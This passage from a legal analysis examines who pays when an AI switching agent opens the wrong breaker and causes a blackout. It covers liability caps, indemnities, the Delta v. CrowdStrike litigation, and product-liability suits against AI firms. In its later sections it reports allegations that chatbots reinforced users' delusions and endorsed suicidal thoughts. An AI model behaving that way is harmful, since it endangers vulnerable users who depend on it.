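When a third party sues, an indemnity matters more than the liability cap, because the cap usually does not apply to the indemnity. All three developers promise to defend buyers against claims that the service infringes a copyright, patent or similar right. Google publishes a list of the generative AI products its additional indemnity covers. None of the developers' standard indemnities covers a claim that a model's output caused an injury, a fire or a blackout.

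Buyers promise more in return. The OpenAI agreement requires them to cover third-party claims related to their own applications. The switching agent is such an application, so if an injured householder sued OpenAI, the integrator would have to pay for the defense and any judgment. The clause makes no exception for cases where the model was at fault. Many American courts require very clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, so the integrator could argue that the clause doesn't cover OpenAI's own negligence, but that argument might not succeed.

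Anthropic's clause is narrower. The integrator must cover claims related to its inputs or to uses that break the usage policy. If the approval step was on and a qualified person approved the bad order, the integrator may owe Anthropic nothing. If the step was off and nobody was watching, the indemnity applies and has no limit. The reference to inputs could extend the indemnity further in Anthropic's favor, since every model output responds to some input. The integrator does not have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of contract, but this exception does not list ordinary negligence.

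A distributor that pays injured customers therefore faces a cap on its claim at each link up the chain, while a developer that pays them can claim the whole amount from the integrator. But an integrator with $3m in assets cannot honor a promise to cover $5m of injury claims, so the developer would recover only part of its loss.

### How terms pass through the integrator

An operator that buys a finished product usually has no contract with the developer. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI signed a three-year agreement with ServiceNow, whose software many large organizations use for IT and customer service. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and ServiceNow partner to embed AI agents across business software* (2026) reports that ServiceNow will build OpenAI's models into its platforms and has made a revenue commitment to OpenAI. A ServiceNow customer that uses an agent built on those models deals with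 ServiceNow rather than OpenAI.

Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a rule lawyers call privity. Under Anthropic's terms, the people and companies that use a buyer's product are "Users", who have duties through the buyer but no right to compensation. However, Google's terms, including the ban on high-risk use, apply directly to an operator that buys Google's cloud services through a reseller.

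Integrators tend to pass the developer's restrictions on to operators. IPsoft, a vendor of AI software, applies its general warranty disclaimers and liability limits to its AI features and requires customers to follow third-party providers' terms. It also does not cover claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property. A customer could therefore lack that protection, which developers commonly give their direct buyers.

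The pass-through can fail in two ways. If the integrator does not tell the distributor about the usage policy, the distributor may turn off the approval step without knowing that it matters to the developer. If the integrator promises a utility more than the developer promised the integrator, it must bear the difference. For example, an integrator that guarantees correct switching while its supplier provides the model "as is" in effect insures the utility against the model's switching errors.

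The developer can also gain protection from a contract it never signed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both limit the liability of each party's "licensors", the companies that license technology to that party. If the integrator copies this wording into its contract with the distributor, the developer could argue that it is one of the integrator's licensors and that the limit therefore covers the distributor's claims against it. Utility lawyers focused on the integrator's own cap could easily miss the word "licensors".

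### What a large operator can negotiate

Large buyers can get different terms. A separately signed agreement overrides Google's published terms, and Anthropic allows amendments that both sides sign. But some restrictions can remain even for large buyers, and the Google agreement that a reseller offers on a US federal purchasing schedule still bans high-risk activities.

Contracts for conventional power equipment provide a benchmark. The 2017 standard plant contract from FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, caps the supplier's total liability at the contract price unless the parties choose another figure. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or to the supplier's indemnity for injuries to third parties arising from its work. A utility used to these terms for transformers could reasonably ask why the contract for the software that switches them limits liability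 to one year's fees.

The integrator is more likely than the developer to agree to a higher liability cap, because it wants the utility as a reference customer and knows the application. A common compromise is a separate, higher cap for specified losses, such as injury or property damage. The operator can recover up to the cap only if the liable company can pay, so a careful operator also asks for proof of insurance that covers AI errors and physical damage.

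Other concessions concern what the operator gets to know:

- **Service levels** are promises about performance, usually backed by credits against future bills. Most of them measure whether the service is available. In the hypothetical blackout the agent was available throughout and opened the wrong breaker, so a distributor needs a commitment on wrong or unsafe commands as well.
- **Audit rights** let the operator or an independent expert inspect the supplier's testing. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a buyer may request independent audit reports once a year, but they cover security controls and not how reliably the model acts.
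- **Incident logs** record the data the agent received, the commands it issued and who approved them. Without them, the distributor may be unable to prove whether the model, the integrator's instructions or its own network map was wrong.
- **Notice of model changes** gives the operator time to retest. OpenAI promises notice when an update materially reduces what the service can do. Google promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service without a similar replacement. An update that makes the model read a network diagram slightly differently might trigger neither promise.

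Some of these rights appear in standard contract clauses for public purchases of AI, an updated version of which was published in March 2025 by a group supported by the European Commission. The clauses include duties to keep logs, enable human oversight, correct faults and cooperate with audits. They leave liability to the rest of the contract, so a water authority that adopted them unchanged would learn more about a failure but would not recover more money.

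The reliability standard CIP-013 already gives American electricity companies a reason to ask vendors for information. It requires owners of important grid control systems to have a plan for supplier risks, including how they will learn of security incidents and known vulnerabilities at their vendors. The standard does not dictate contract terms, and because it addresses cybersecurity, it may not cover a model that makes poor decisions without any intrusion. Utilities could extend the same purchasing process to cover unsafe model outputs at little cost.

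### The loss under different terms

Suppose the distributor was grossly negligent and its loss is $10m. With twelve-month caps in both contracts, it can recover at most $2m from the integrator, which can recover at most $0.3m from the developer. If both recover the maximum, the distributor bears $8m of the loss and the integrator $1.7m. To recover anything, the distributor would first have to prove that the integrator broke the contract, and the integrator would reply that the distributor's own recklessness caused the blackout.

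| Situation | Customers and injured people | Distributor | Integrator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor only ordinarily negligent; caps at both links | $99m | $0 | $0.7m | $0.3m |
| Distributor grossly negligent; caps at both links | $90m | $8m | $1.7m | $0.3m |
| Same, but contracts exclude payments to others as consequential loss | $90m | $9m | $1m | $0 |
| Integrator's cap raised to $10m, but it has only $3m | $90m | $6.7m | $3m | $0.3m |

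In the first row, the distributor owes its customers nothing, and its own $1m of costs fits under the integrator's cap. In the third row, it recovers only those costs. The developer pays nothing because its contract with the integrator treats the integrator's payment to the distributor as consequential loss.

In the last row, the distributor has negotiated a cap five times higher than the standard one but recovers only $1.3m more, because the integrator becomes insolvent after paying out everything it owns plus the $0.3m from the developer. Requiring $7m of insurance would have been worth more to the distributor than the higher cap alone.

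Under its contracts, the developer would pay at most $0.3m, or 0.3 percent of the total loss, even if its own mistake caused the blackout. It could owe more if an exception applied or someone outside the contracts sued it successfully.

### The case for leaving it to contract

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, wants contracts to play a larger role and tort suits a smaller one in deciding who pays for harm from AI. The companies involved know their own systems and can agree in advance who will test what, who will insure and at what price. A jury decides years later, without having seen the alternatives the companies weighed.

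The argument for limiting the developer's liability is strong for a general-purpose model. The developer in the hypothetical case earns $0.3m a year from the integrator and may not know that its model runs breakers. If such a blackout happened once in a hundred years of service, liability for the full $100m would cost the developer an average of $1m a year, more than three times its fee. It would have to raise its price sharply or refuse infrastructure work. Liability for the distributor's $10m alone would cost $0.1m a year, a third of the fee. The distributor chose which breakers to connect and can keep staff on duty, so it can reduce the risk more cheaply than a developer that has never seen the network.

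Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a system that goes beyond contracts, in which private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, would certify developers that volunteer to meet their standards. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. A utility that ignored the conditions on autonomous control might count as misusing the model. It would be harder to call it misuse if an agent opened the wrong breaker while everyone followed the instructions.

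The main objection is that customers and injured people, who bear between $90m and $99m of the hypothetical loss, took no part in either negotiation. The companies can bargain efficiently over the remaining $1m to $10m and still have little reason to prevent the larger loss, because their prices don't reflect it. An integrator that offered a safer agent for an extra $0.5m a year might save customers $1m a year on average, but the distributor would save at most $0.1m and could sensibly decline the offer.

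The utility commission can arguably represent customers by refusing to approve the tariff's liability limit for automated switching unless the utility obtains adequate terms from its suppliers. That would be a sensible use of its power, but the commission would have to review the AI contracts. Drivers at junctions left dark by an outage are not covered by the tariff and have no such representative. The contracts cannot take away their right to sue the developer, so developers ask buyers for indemnities against such claims.

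Many of the buyers did not really negotiate either. A small water company that clicks "I agree" accepts terms that Anthropic can change on 30 days' notice. Contract seems a reasonable way to divide the $10m between companies with lawyers, insurance and a choice of suppliers. It is much less suited to dividing the $90m, and a liability cap set at a year's fees is not based on what a careless switching order could cost.

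## When an operator can recover more than the contract allows

With twelve-month caps in both contracts, the distributor in the hypothetical blackout recovers at most $2m of its $10m loss. American courts sometimes let a buyer recover more than a cap allows, usually because the supplier was grossly negligent or worse, or lied to make the sale. Delta Air Lines is testing these exceptions by seeking about $500m from CrowdStrike for the July 2024 outage. CrowdStrike's lawyers put the most the company could owe in the single-digit millions.

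### The update and its cost

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack. It runs at the core of Windows, so a fault in Falcon can stop the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a small file that changed what Falcon looked for, and more than eight million computers crashed. CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, found that the file made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list of 20. An automatic checker had passed the file because it also had a bug. CrowdStrike had not tried the file on a small group of customers' computers first.

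Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Stempel reports in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* that the airline put its lost revenue and added expenses at $550m and its fuel savings at $50m. Even $9m from CrowdStrike would cover less than 2 percent of the $500m net loss.

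### The Georgia ruling, claim by claim

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. FMG Law reports that CrowdStrike sued Delta in federal court the same day, asking the court to declare that the contract's limits applied and that CrowdStrike had not been grossly negligent. In the state case, CrowdStrike asked Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe to dismiss every claim except breach of contract. She ruled on 16 May 2025.

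| Delta's claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | CrowdStrike did not challenge it at this stage |
| Gross negligence | Continues | Delta alleged almost no testing and no staged release |
| Computer trespass | Continues | Delta alleged that it had opted out of automatic updates |
| Trespass to personal property | Apparently continues | Reports list no dismissal |
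| Fraud | Partly dismissed | Statements made before the 2022 contract are out |
| Defective product | Withdrawn | Delta dropped it before the ruling |
| Unfair business practices | Withdrawn | Delta dropped it before the ruling |

To support its gross negligence claim, Delta alleged that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error. Ellerbe noted, too, that CrowdStrike's own president had conceded in public that the company got things "horribly wrong". She found these allegations sufficient under the "indulgent standards" for a motion to dismiss, as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

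Those standards explain much of the result. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. Federal judges require facts that make the claim plausible. Transportation Today explains that a Georgia judge must be certain the claim could not succeed before dismissing it. CrowdStrike had not yet presented any evidence about its testing, so Ellerbe's decision is weak evidence of who will win.

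The trespass claim rests on a Georgia statute that lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their computer without authority and disrupts it. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike pushed the update onto Delta's computers despite Delta's settings. ch-aviation reports a further allegation that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny. CrowdStrike replied that its services agreement authorized the access.

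Delta's fraud claim probably survived in part, though press accounts disagree. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* and Transportation Today report that the judge dismissed it. Stempel reports that a narrower version survived, based on an alleged promise not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers, and ch-aviation also describes only a partial dismissal. Both outlets that report a full dismissal quote Judge Ellerbe describing the fraud claim as "more limited" than Delta had alleged, which suggests that she narrowed the claim rather than dismissing it.

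Delta did less well on the economic loss rule, the issue that matters most for how much it can recover. The rule, which CrowdStrike relied on, generally confines a contracting party with purely financial losses to its contract claim. Ellerbe rejected Delta's general arguments against applying it, writing that both companies were sophisticated and that if they had wanted to avoid the rule, "they could have clearly done so." By CrowdStrike's account in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies, which courts rarely find in an ordinary business deal. CrowdStrike is an interested party, but its account fits the passages of the order that reporters quoted.

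### The slow recovery and the case since 2025

CrowdStrike's second defense is that Delta caused much of its own loss. American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta took five. CrowdStrike blames Delta's aging systems and says Delta repeatedly refused help. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, responded in August 2024 that the airline depended on Windows more than its rivals did and that CrowdStrike had offered nothing beyond free consulting advice.

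If a jury accepts CrowdStrike's argument that Delta was to blame for its slow recovery, it could reduce the damages even after finding gross negligence. For example, if Delta's $500m loss was spread evenly over the five days, blaming Delta for the last two would cut the claim by $200m, to $300m. The liability cap is therefore worth far more to CrowdStrike than the argument about Delta's slow recovery.

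CrowdStrike said in its March 2026 annual report that the case was still in discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. News outlets had reported no trial or ruling on whether the cap applies by early December 2026.

The outage has still cost CrowdStrike about $178m over two financial years, after insurance, according to its accounts. The company has also offered settlements to some customers. It describes the amounts as immaterial, and its insurers will cover them in full.

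United claimed on its cyber insurance instead. According to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), seven insurers paid, and United is suing the eighth, Homesite, for its $5m share. An operator with enough insurance may not need to prove gross negligence to recover its losses.

### Why the contract usually controls

The leading American case on the economic loss rule is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1986. Transamerica Delaval had built turbines for four oil tankers. The turbines broke down and damaged only themselves, and the companies that had chartered the ships sued in tort for repairs and lost income. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no tort duty to stop a product from damaging itself.

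In *East River*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer cannot sue a manufacturer in tort when a defective product damages only itself. Its main reason was that a buyer can bargain over quality, paying more for a strong warranty or less for a weak one. A tort claim would let the buyer pay the low price and then collect as if it had paid the high one. The court warned that if tort law expanded too far, contract law would "drown in a sea of tort." *East River* was a maritime case, so state courts did not have to follow it, but most have adopted some version of the rule.

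The economic loss rule does not bar tort claims for damage to other property. If the switching agent had sent too much current through a transformer and destroyed it, the distributor could sue the integrator in tort for the transformer, because it bought the transformer separately from the agent. The cap might still limit the damages. The distributor's $10m loss consists entirely of emergency costs and money it owes to customers, so most courts would treat all of it as economic loss. Different rules govern contribution, which is the right to make others who share the blame pay part of what the distributor owes customers.

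A buyer can also avoid the rule if the supplier broke a duty that exists regardless of any contract. A computer trespass statute creates such a duty, since strangers must obey it too. A relationship of special trust also creates one, which is why Delta alleged such a relationship. Washington State's courts have renamed their rule the "independent duty doctrine".

The most useful precedent for an electricity distributor is probably *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1992. A company that monitored fire alarms for a Manhattan skyscraper disregarded signals from the building after a confused telephone call about whether the system was in service, and the fire spread. The court held that the company owed a duty of care apart from its contract, because fire monitoring affects the public and a failure can be catastrophic. A distributor could make the same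 argument about software that switches live power lines. The integrator would respond that the fire physically damaged the skyscraper, while the distributor lost only money.

### Gross negligence and the cap

A buyer whose tort claim survives the economic loss rule still faces the contract's liability cap. In *Sommer*, the court also held that if a jury found the monitoring company grossly negligent, the clause limiting its liability would be unenforceable. The court treated a cap at a nominal sum like a complete release. The reasoning is that a supplier has too little incentive to behave well if it knows its liability is capped however badly it behaves.

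States differ in how firmly they apply this exception and in what they mean by gross negligence.

| State | Effect on a limit | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Courts generally refuse to enforce it | Lack of the slight care that even an inattentive person would take |
| New York | Courts refuse to enforce it | Reckless indifference to others' rights, close to intentional wrongdoing |
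| California | Courts generally refuse to enforce full releases; caps are less settled | Lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from normal practice |
| Texas | Appeals courts disagree | Extreme risk that the supplier actually knew about |

New York's standard for setting aside a liability cap is harder to meet than the slight-care test that Con Edison failed in *Food Pageant*. A distributor could therefore be grossly negligent toward its customers while a cap still protected an integrator that behaved just as badly.

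Other courts look at the size of the cap. In *Valhal Corp. v. Sullivan Associates* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law enforced an architecture firm's $50,000 cap against an ordinary negligence claim of more than $2m. The cap was about seven times the firm's fee, and the court reasoned that this exposure gave the firm enough reason to be careful. That reasoning applies less well to the integrator, whose $2m cap equals only one year's fee.

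Two New York alarm cases illustrate the difference between ordinary and gross negligence. In *Colnaghi v. Jewelers Protection Services* (1993), burglars entered an art gallery through a skylight that the alarm company had not wired. The court called this ordinary negligence at most, so the contract still protected the company. In *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012), a bank alleged that its alarm companies had known for weeks, if not months, that the equipment was malfunctioning and had neither investigated nor told the bank. That was enough to allege gross negligence. Failing to wire the skylight was arguably the more obvious mistake, but nobody had done it knowingly.

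### Fraud, unfair terms and failed remedies

A supplier generally cannot use a liability cap to limit what it owes for a deliberate lie. In *Abry Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006), a Delaware judge held that the seller of a company could not rely on a $20m cap if it had knowingly put false statements in the contract. An integrator that warranted that the agent had never opened a wrong breaker in trials, knowing that it had, would risk losing its cap in the same way.

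It is harder for an operator to recover for false statements made outside the contract. Many commercial contracts include a clause declaring that the written agreement is the whole deal, and a buyer who has signed one often cannot base a claim on what the vendor said during the sale. That may be why Delta lost the part of its fraud claim about statements made before the contract. A distributor that relies on a vendor's test results should have them written into the agreement.

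If a court applies the Uniform Commercial Code to the software, the operator has two more arguments. The first is that a term is unconscionable, which usually means that it is harsh and the buyer had no real chance to notice or negotiate it. A court can refuse to enforce such a term. The code treats a limit on commercial losses as acceptable unless the buyer shows otherwise, so large companies seldom succeed with this argument, though small ones sometimes do. In *A&M Produce v. FMC Corp.* (1982), a California appeals court refused to enforce a manufacturer's printed exclusions against a farming company that had bought an unsuitable tomato-sorting machine. A small water company that clicked "I agree" looks more like that farming company than like Delta, so it may have a better chance of succeeding.

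The second argument applies when a contract offers only a limited remedy, typically repair, and that remedy "fails of its essential purpose". In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), the supplier of software for medical laboratories had promised to fix any bugs and limited its liability to the contract price. The software never worked reliably. The federal appeals court upheld damages for the buyer's consequential losses because the supplier had failed so completely that it could no longer rely on the limit. Other courts enforce an exclusion of consequential losses even when the repair remedy has failed.

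In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), by contrast, the Washington Supreme Court enforced a license that limited damages to the price of the software. A construction company had used Timberline's program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95m too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had given some other customers a corrected version. The court still upheld the limit because such limits were common in the trade and this one was not unconscionable.

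The blackout looks more like *Mortenson* than *RRX*, because the agent presumably switched correctly many times before it opened the wrong breaker. But Mortenson sued for breach of warranty and did not argue gross negligence. A New York court might well have refused to enforce the liability limit if shown proof that a supplier knew of a dangerous fault and told only some of its customers.

### When a developer's conduct would be gross negligence

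The $0.3m cap on the integrator's claims against the developer would stop applying only if the developer's own conduct was bad enough to trigger an exception in the contract, like the one in OpenAI's, or to defeat the cap under state law.

The facts most damaging to the developer would be about what it knew. Suppose its tests before release showed that the model often confused breakers with similar labels, managers saw the results, and the company still told integrators that the model was ready for switching work. That would resemble *Abacus*, and it could satisfy even the Texas test. The case would be nearly as strong if another utility had already reported the same error and the developer had neither investigated it nor warned anyone.

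An untested change to a live model would come closest to the CrowdStrike case. Integrators often tie a product to one dated version of a model so that the product keeps behaving as it did in trials. If the developer replaced that version without notice and skipped its usual tests, the integrator could make almost the same allegations as Delta. A trespass claim would be weaker, because the model normally runs on the developer's own servers. The integrator's case would be stronger if the developer's written policy required a staged release and a manager had overruled it to meet a launch date.

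Delta's best argument, that one test on one computer would have caught the error, usually won't work against a developer. The Falcon file crashed Windows machines as soon as they processed it, but a model might open the wrong breaker only once in 10,000 orders. A trial of 1,000 orders would then have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem, and reaching a 95 percent chance would take about 30,000 orders. A developer that ran a sensible trial and missed the fault was at worst careless.

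Several other facts would prove little:

- The model gave a wrong answer, or the developer cannot explain why it chose that breaker.
- The developer never tested the model on this distributor's network, which it had never seen. This is close to the unwired skylight.
- Researchers discovered the weakness only after the blackout.
- The developer had warned buyers that the model makes mistakes and that a qualified person must supervise it. This would help the developer, unless the general warning concealed a specific and much worse fault that it knew about.

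An integrator may find proof harder to get than Delta did. CrowdStrike published a detailed account of its error, and its president apologized publicly. An integrator in private arbitration with a developer may know only that the model chose the wrong breaker, and would struggle to allege more without the developer's internal test results.

Even clear proof against the developer may not help the distributor, whose contract is with the integrator. The next table shows who bears the distributor's $10m loss under different findings. It assumes that gross negligence removes both the cap and the exclusion of consequential loss, that the integrator still has only $3m of its own, and that the court does not reduce damages for the distributor's fault.

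| Which supplier was grossly negligent | Distributor | Integrator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $8m | $1.7m | $0.3m |
| Developer only | $8m | $0 | $2m |
| Integrator only | $6.7m | $3m | $0.3m |
| Both | $0 | $0 | $10m |

If only the developer was grossly negligent, the distributor recovers nothing extra because the integrator's cap still holds. The integrator owes $2m and passes that whole liability to the developer. The distributor recovers everything only if neither cap applies and the integrator collects the full amount from the developer. Even then, if the integrator is insolvent, its other creditors could take part of the money first.

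The no-deduction assumption also favors the distributor. The distributor owes its customers the $9m only because it was grossly negligent itself, and both suppliers would make the same argument CrowdStrike makes about Delta. Here they could point to a specific act, since the distributor was running the agent with the human approval step turned off.

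## Claims by customers and bystanders against the developer under US law

Liability caps bind only the companies that agreed to them. A householder whose freezer thawed in the hypothetical blackout and a driver who crashed at a dark junction never accepted the developer's terms, so both can sue the developer for their full loss. They have good reason to try, because the distributor's tariff defeats most claims against the distributor for ordinary negligence. The tariff covers the electricity service and does not normally protect the developer.

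No American court seems to have decided a claim by a customer or bystander against an AI developer over an outage. The closest rulings concern plane crashes, chatbots and the CrowdStrike update of July 2024.

### A duty to people the developer never dealt with

A negligence claim requires a duty of care. In the nineteenth century, the maker of a faulty product generally owed that duty only to its own buyer. *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) did the most to end that restriction. MacPherson was driving a Buick he had bought from a dealer when a wooden wheel collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. Cardozo, writing for the New York Court of Appeals, held that Buick owed a duty of care to the people it could expect to use the car, because a carelessly built car is dangerous. He left open whether the wheel's maker also owed a duty, and later courts decided that makers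 of parts do. In the blackout, the integrator corresponds to Buick and the developer to the wheel maker.

Many states now start from a general duty of care whenever conduct creates a risk of physical harm. In Florida's leading case, *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), Thomas McCain's trenching machine struck a buried cable after an employee of the electric utility had marked where it was safe to dig. The state supreme court held that a duty exists when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for others.

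Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, applied that test in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user, died by suicide in 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Conway held that, on the facts Garcia alleged, releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control.

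The developer of a switching model would deny that it had control, because it cannot see the network and did not choose which breakers to connect. The claimants would reply that it controls the training, the testing and the conditions of access. They could also point to its published policies, since a developer that sets conditions for using its model to control high-voltage circuits has plainly foreseen that use.

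In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be weaker after a blackout, because the electricity distributor would have been using the model for its intended purpose, and no crime would have come between that use and the harm.

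The bigger obstacle is that some courts are reluctant to let outage victims sue anyone. New York's highest court denied Julius Strauss a claim against Con Edison for a fall on an unlit stairway, and Texas courts have held that power generators owe no duty of continuous supply to retail customers. Judges in those states may not want to give a stranger more rights against a software supplier than against the electricity company. New York does make an exception when a contractor "launches a force or instrument of harm", under its highest court's decision in *Espinal v. Melville Snow Contractors* (2002). That phrase describes an agent that energizes a line under repair well, but it describes one that only cuts off supply poorly, even though opening a breaker is an active step.

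Courts in states that take Florida's approach would therefore probably recognize a duty covering the $5m of injuries and the $4m of property damage, but it is doubtful that courts in New York and Texas would. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that courts have not yet settled on a general theory of duty for AI.

### From aeronautical charts to chatbots

Carelessness is hard to prove against a developer that tested its model sensibly. Strict liability does not require that proof, but it applies only to products. The Restatement, a summary of American law that many courts follow, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, can count if they are distributed and used in a similar way. Software does not fit this definition neatly, and courts have based their approach largely on cases about printed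 information.

In *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that a navigation chart was a defective product even though the information on it was correct. In 1964 a Bonanza Air Lines plane whose pilots had the chart hit high ground on its approach to Las Vegas. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side, and the two drawings appeared to share a scale, although one covered 15 miles around the airport and the other only three. Bonanza's insurer paid the families and sued Jeppesen, the chart's publisher.

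The same court went further in *Brocklesby v. Jeppesen* (1985). A cargo plane had flown into a mountain in Alaska, killing six people. Jeppesen's chart accurately reproduced a faulty approach procedure designed by the government, and Jeppesen argued that it should not be liable for the government's mistake. The court upheld strict liability because Jeppesen had turned the government's text into a picture, mass-produced it and sold it. A developer might likewise be unable to avoid liability by arguing that its model had learned an error from somebody else's data.

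In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, partly because strict liability might deter authors from publishing. It distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, by comparing the charts to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. The court also suggested in passing that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product.

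Not every court has followed that suggestion. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the algorithm New Jersey used to score defendants for pretrial release, after a released man allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey's statute because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially, and it gave judges information and guidance.

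In *Garcia*, Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from its design. Garcia complained, for example, that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway drew on a Florida trial court's decision that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. She classed what the characters had said about suicide as content, which courts generally do not treat as a product.

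The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech, and said the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should qualify.

Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as treating the chatbot as a consumer product for design claims, while Mondaq describes the question as open. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Conway called the app a product, but only in deciding whether the case could continue, and the parties settled before anyone tested the claims on evidence.

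A ruling on ChatGPT could carry more weight. In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. One claim is on behalf of a bystander, Suzanne Adams, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Her son, a ChatGPT user named Soelberg, killed her and then himself, and the executor of her estate says the chatbot fed his delusions.

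A parallel federal suit over the same deaths is going ahead. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause it, on the procedural ground that the state cases would not resolve every claim. By early December 2026 neither court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the question by statute.

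### When the output operates equipment

A switching order is an easier case for plaintiffs than a conversation because a free speech defense is weak. The agent sends a command to a machine, and the damage follows from the breaker opening, regardless of what anyone thinks of the message. Under the reasoning in *Winter*, software that picks breakers looks more like a compass than a book. Even software that only gives advice might count as a product, since courts treated the Jeppesen charts as products although pilots decided where to fly.

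The developer's better argument is that it sells a service rather than a product, because its model runs on its own computers, changes from time to time and answers requests from subscribers. But the courts in the chart cases relied on the fact that the charts were mass-produced, and a model that thousands of businesses use fits that description. The integrator's agent may fit it less well if the integrator built it for one utility's network.

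The fact that a utility bought the system, rather than the injured person, is a smaller obstacle. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976), Florida's supreme court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders after a road grader ran over a woman crossing a street. She was no more likely to buy a road grader than a householder is to buy a switching agent. This could help people like Strauss, whose claim failed because he was not Con Edison's customer in the place where he fell.

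The claimants would still have to prove a defect. One wrong order in 10,000 is weak evidence of one, because no model is perfect. In many states, a claimant who challenges a design must show a safer one that the company could reasonably have adopted. The claimants might show, for example, that a competitor's model made a tenth as many errors on the same network diagrams, or that the developer could have trained its model to ask for confirmation when two breakers had similar labels.

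### The developer as a maker of parts

Under the Restatement's component-part rule, the supplier of a part, here the developer, is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. A supplier of a sound part is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

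Garcia used this rule against Google. The two founders of Character Technologies had worked there, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how Google later licensed the company's technology, rehired key engineers and provided cloud services. Conway reasoned that if Garcia meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to a Google model whose methods were public, Google had not supplied a part. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google" and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialized chips. Conway found this enough to allege substantial participation. She contrasted it with an earlier case over the seats in 1995 Saturn cars, in which designing the seats together with the carmaker had not been enough.

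Google disputes the premise. It told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The case settled, so no jury will decide who was right. Few developers have such close ties to the companies that build on their models, so *Garcia* is a weak precedent against a developer that sells access on standard terms.

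Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge. Garcia had pointed to internal Google reports on the dangers of Google's own model. Conway noted that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies, whereas Twitter, which the US Supreme Court cleared in 2023 of aiding terrorists, had offered them the same features as everyone else. A developer that knew an integrator was selling a dangerous switching agent and gave the integrator custom help could face the same claim.

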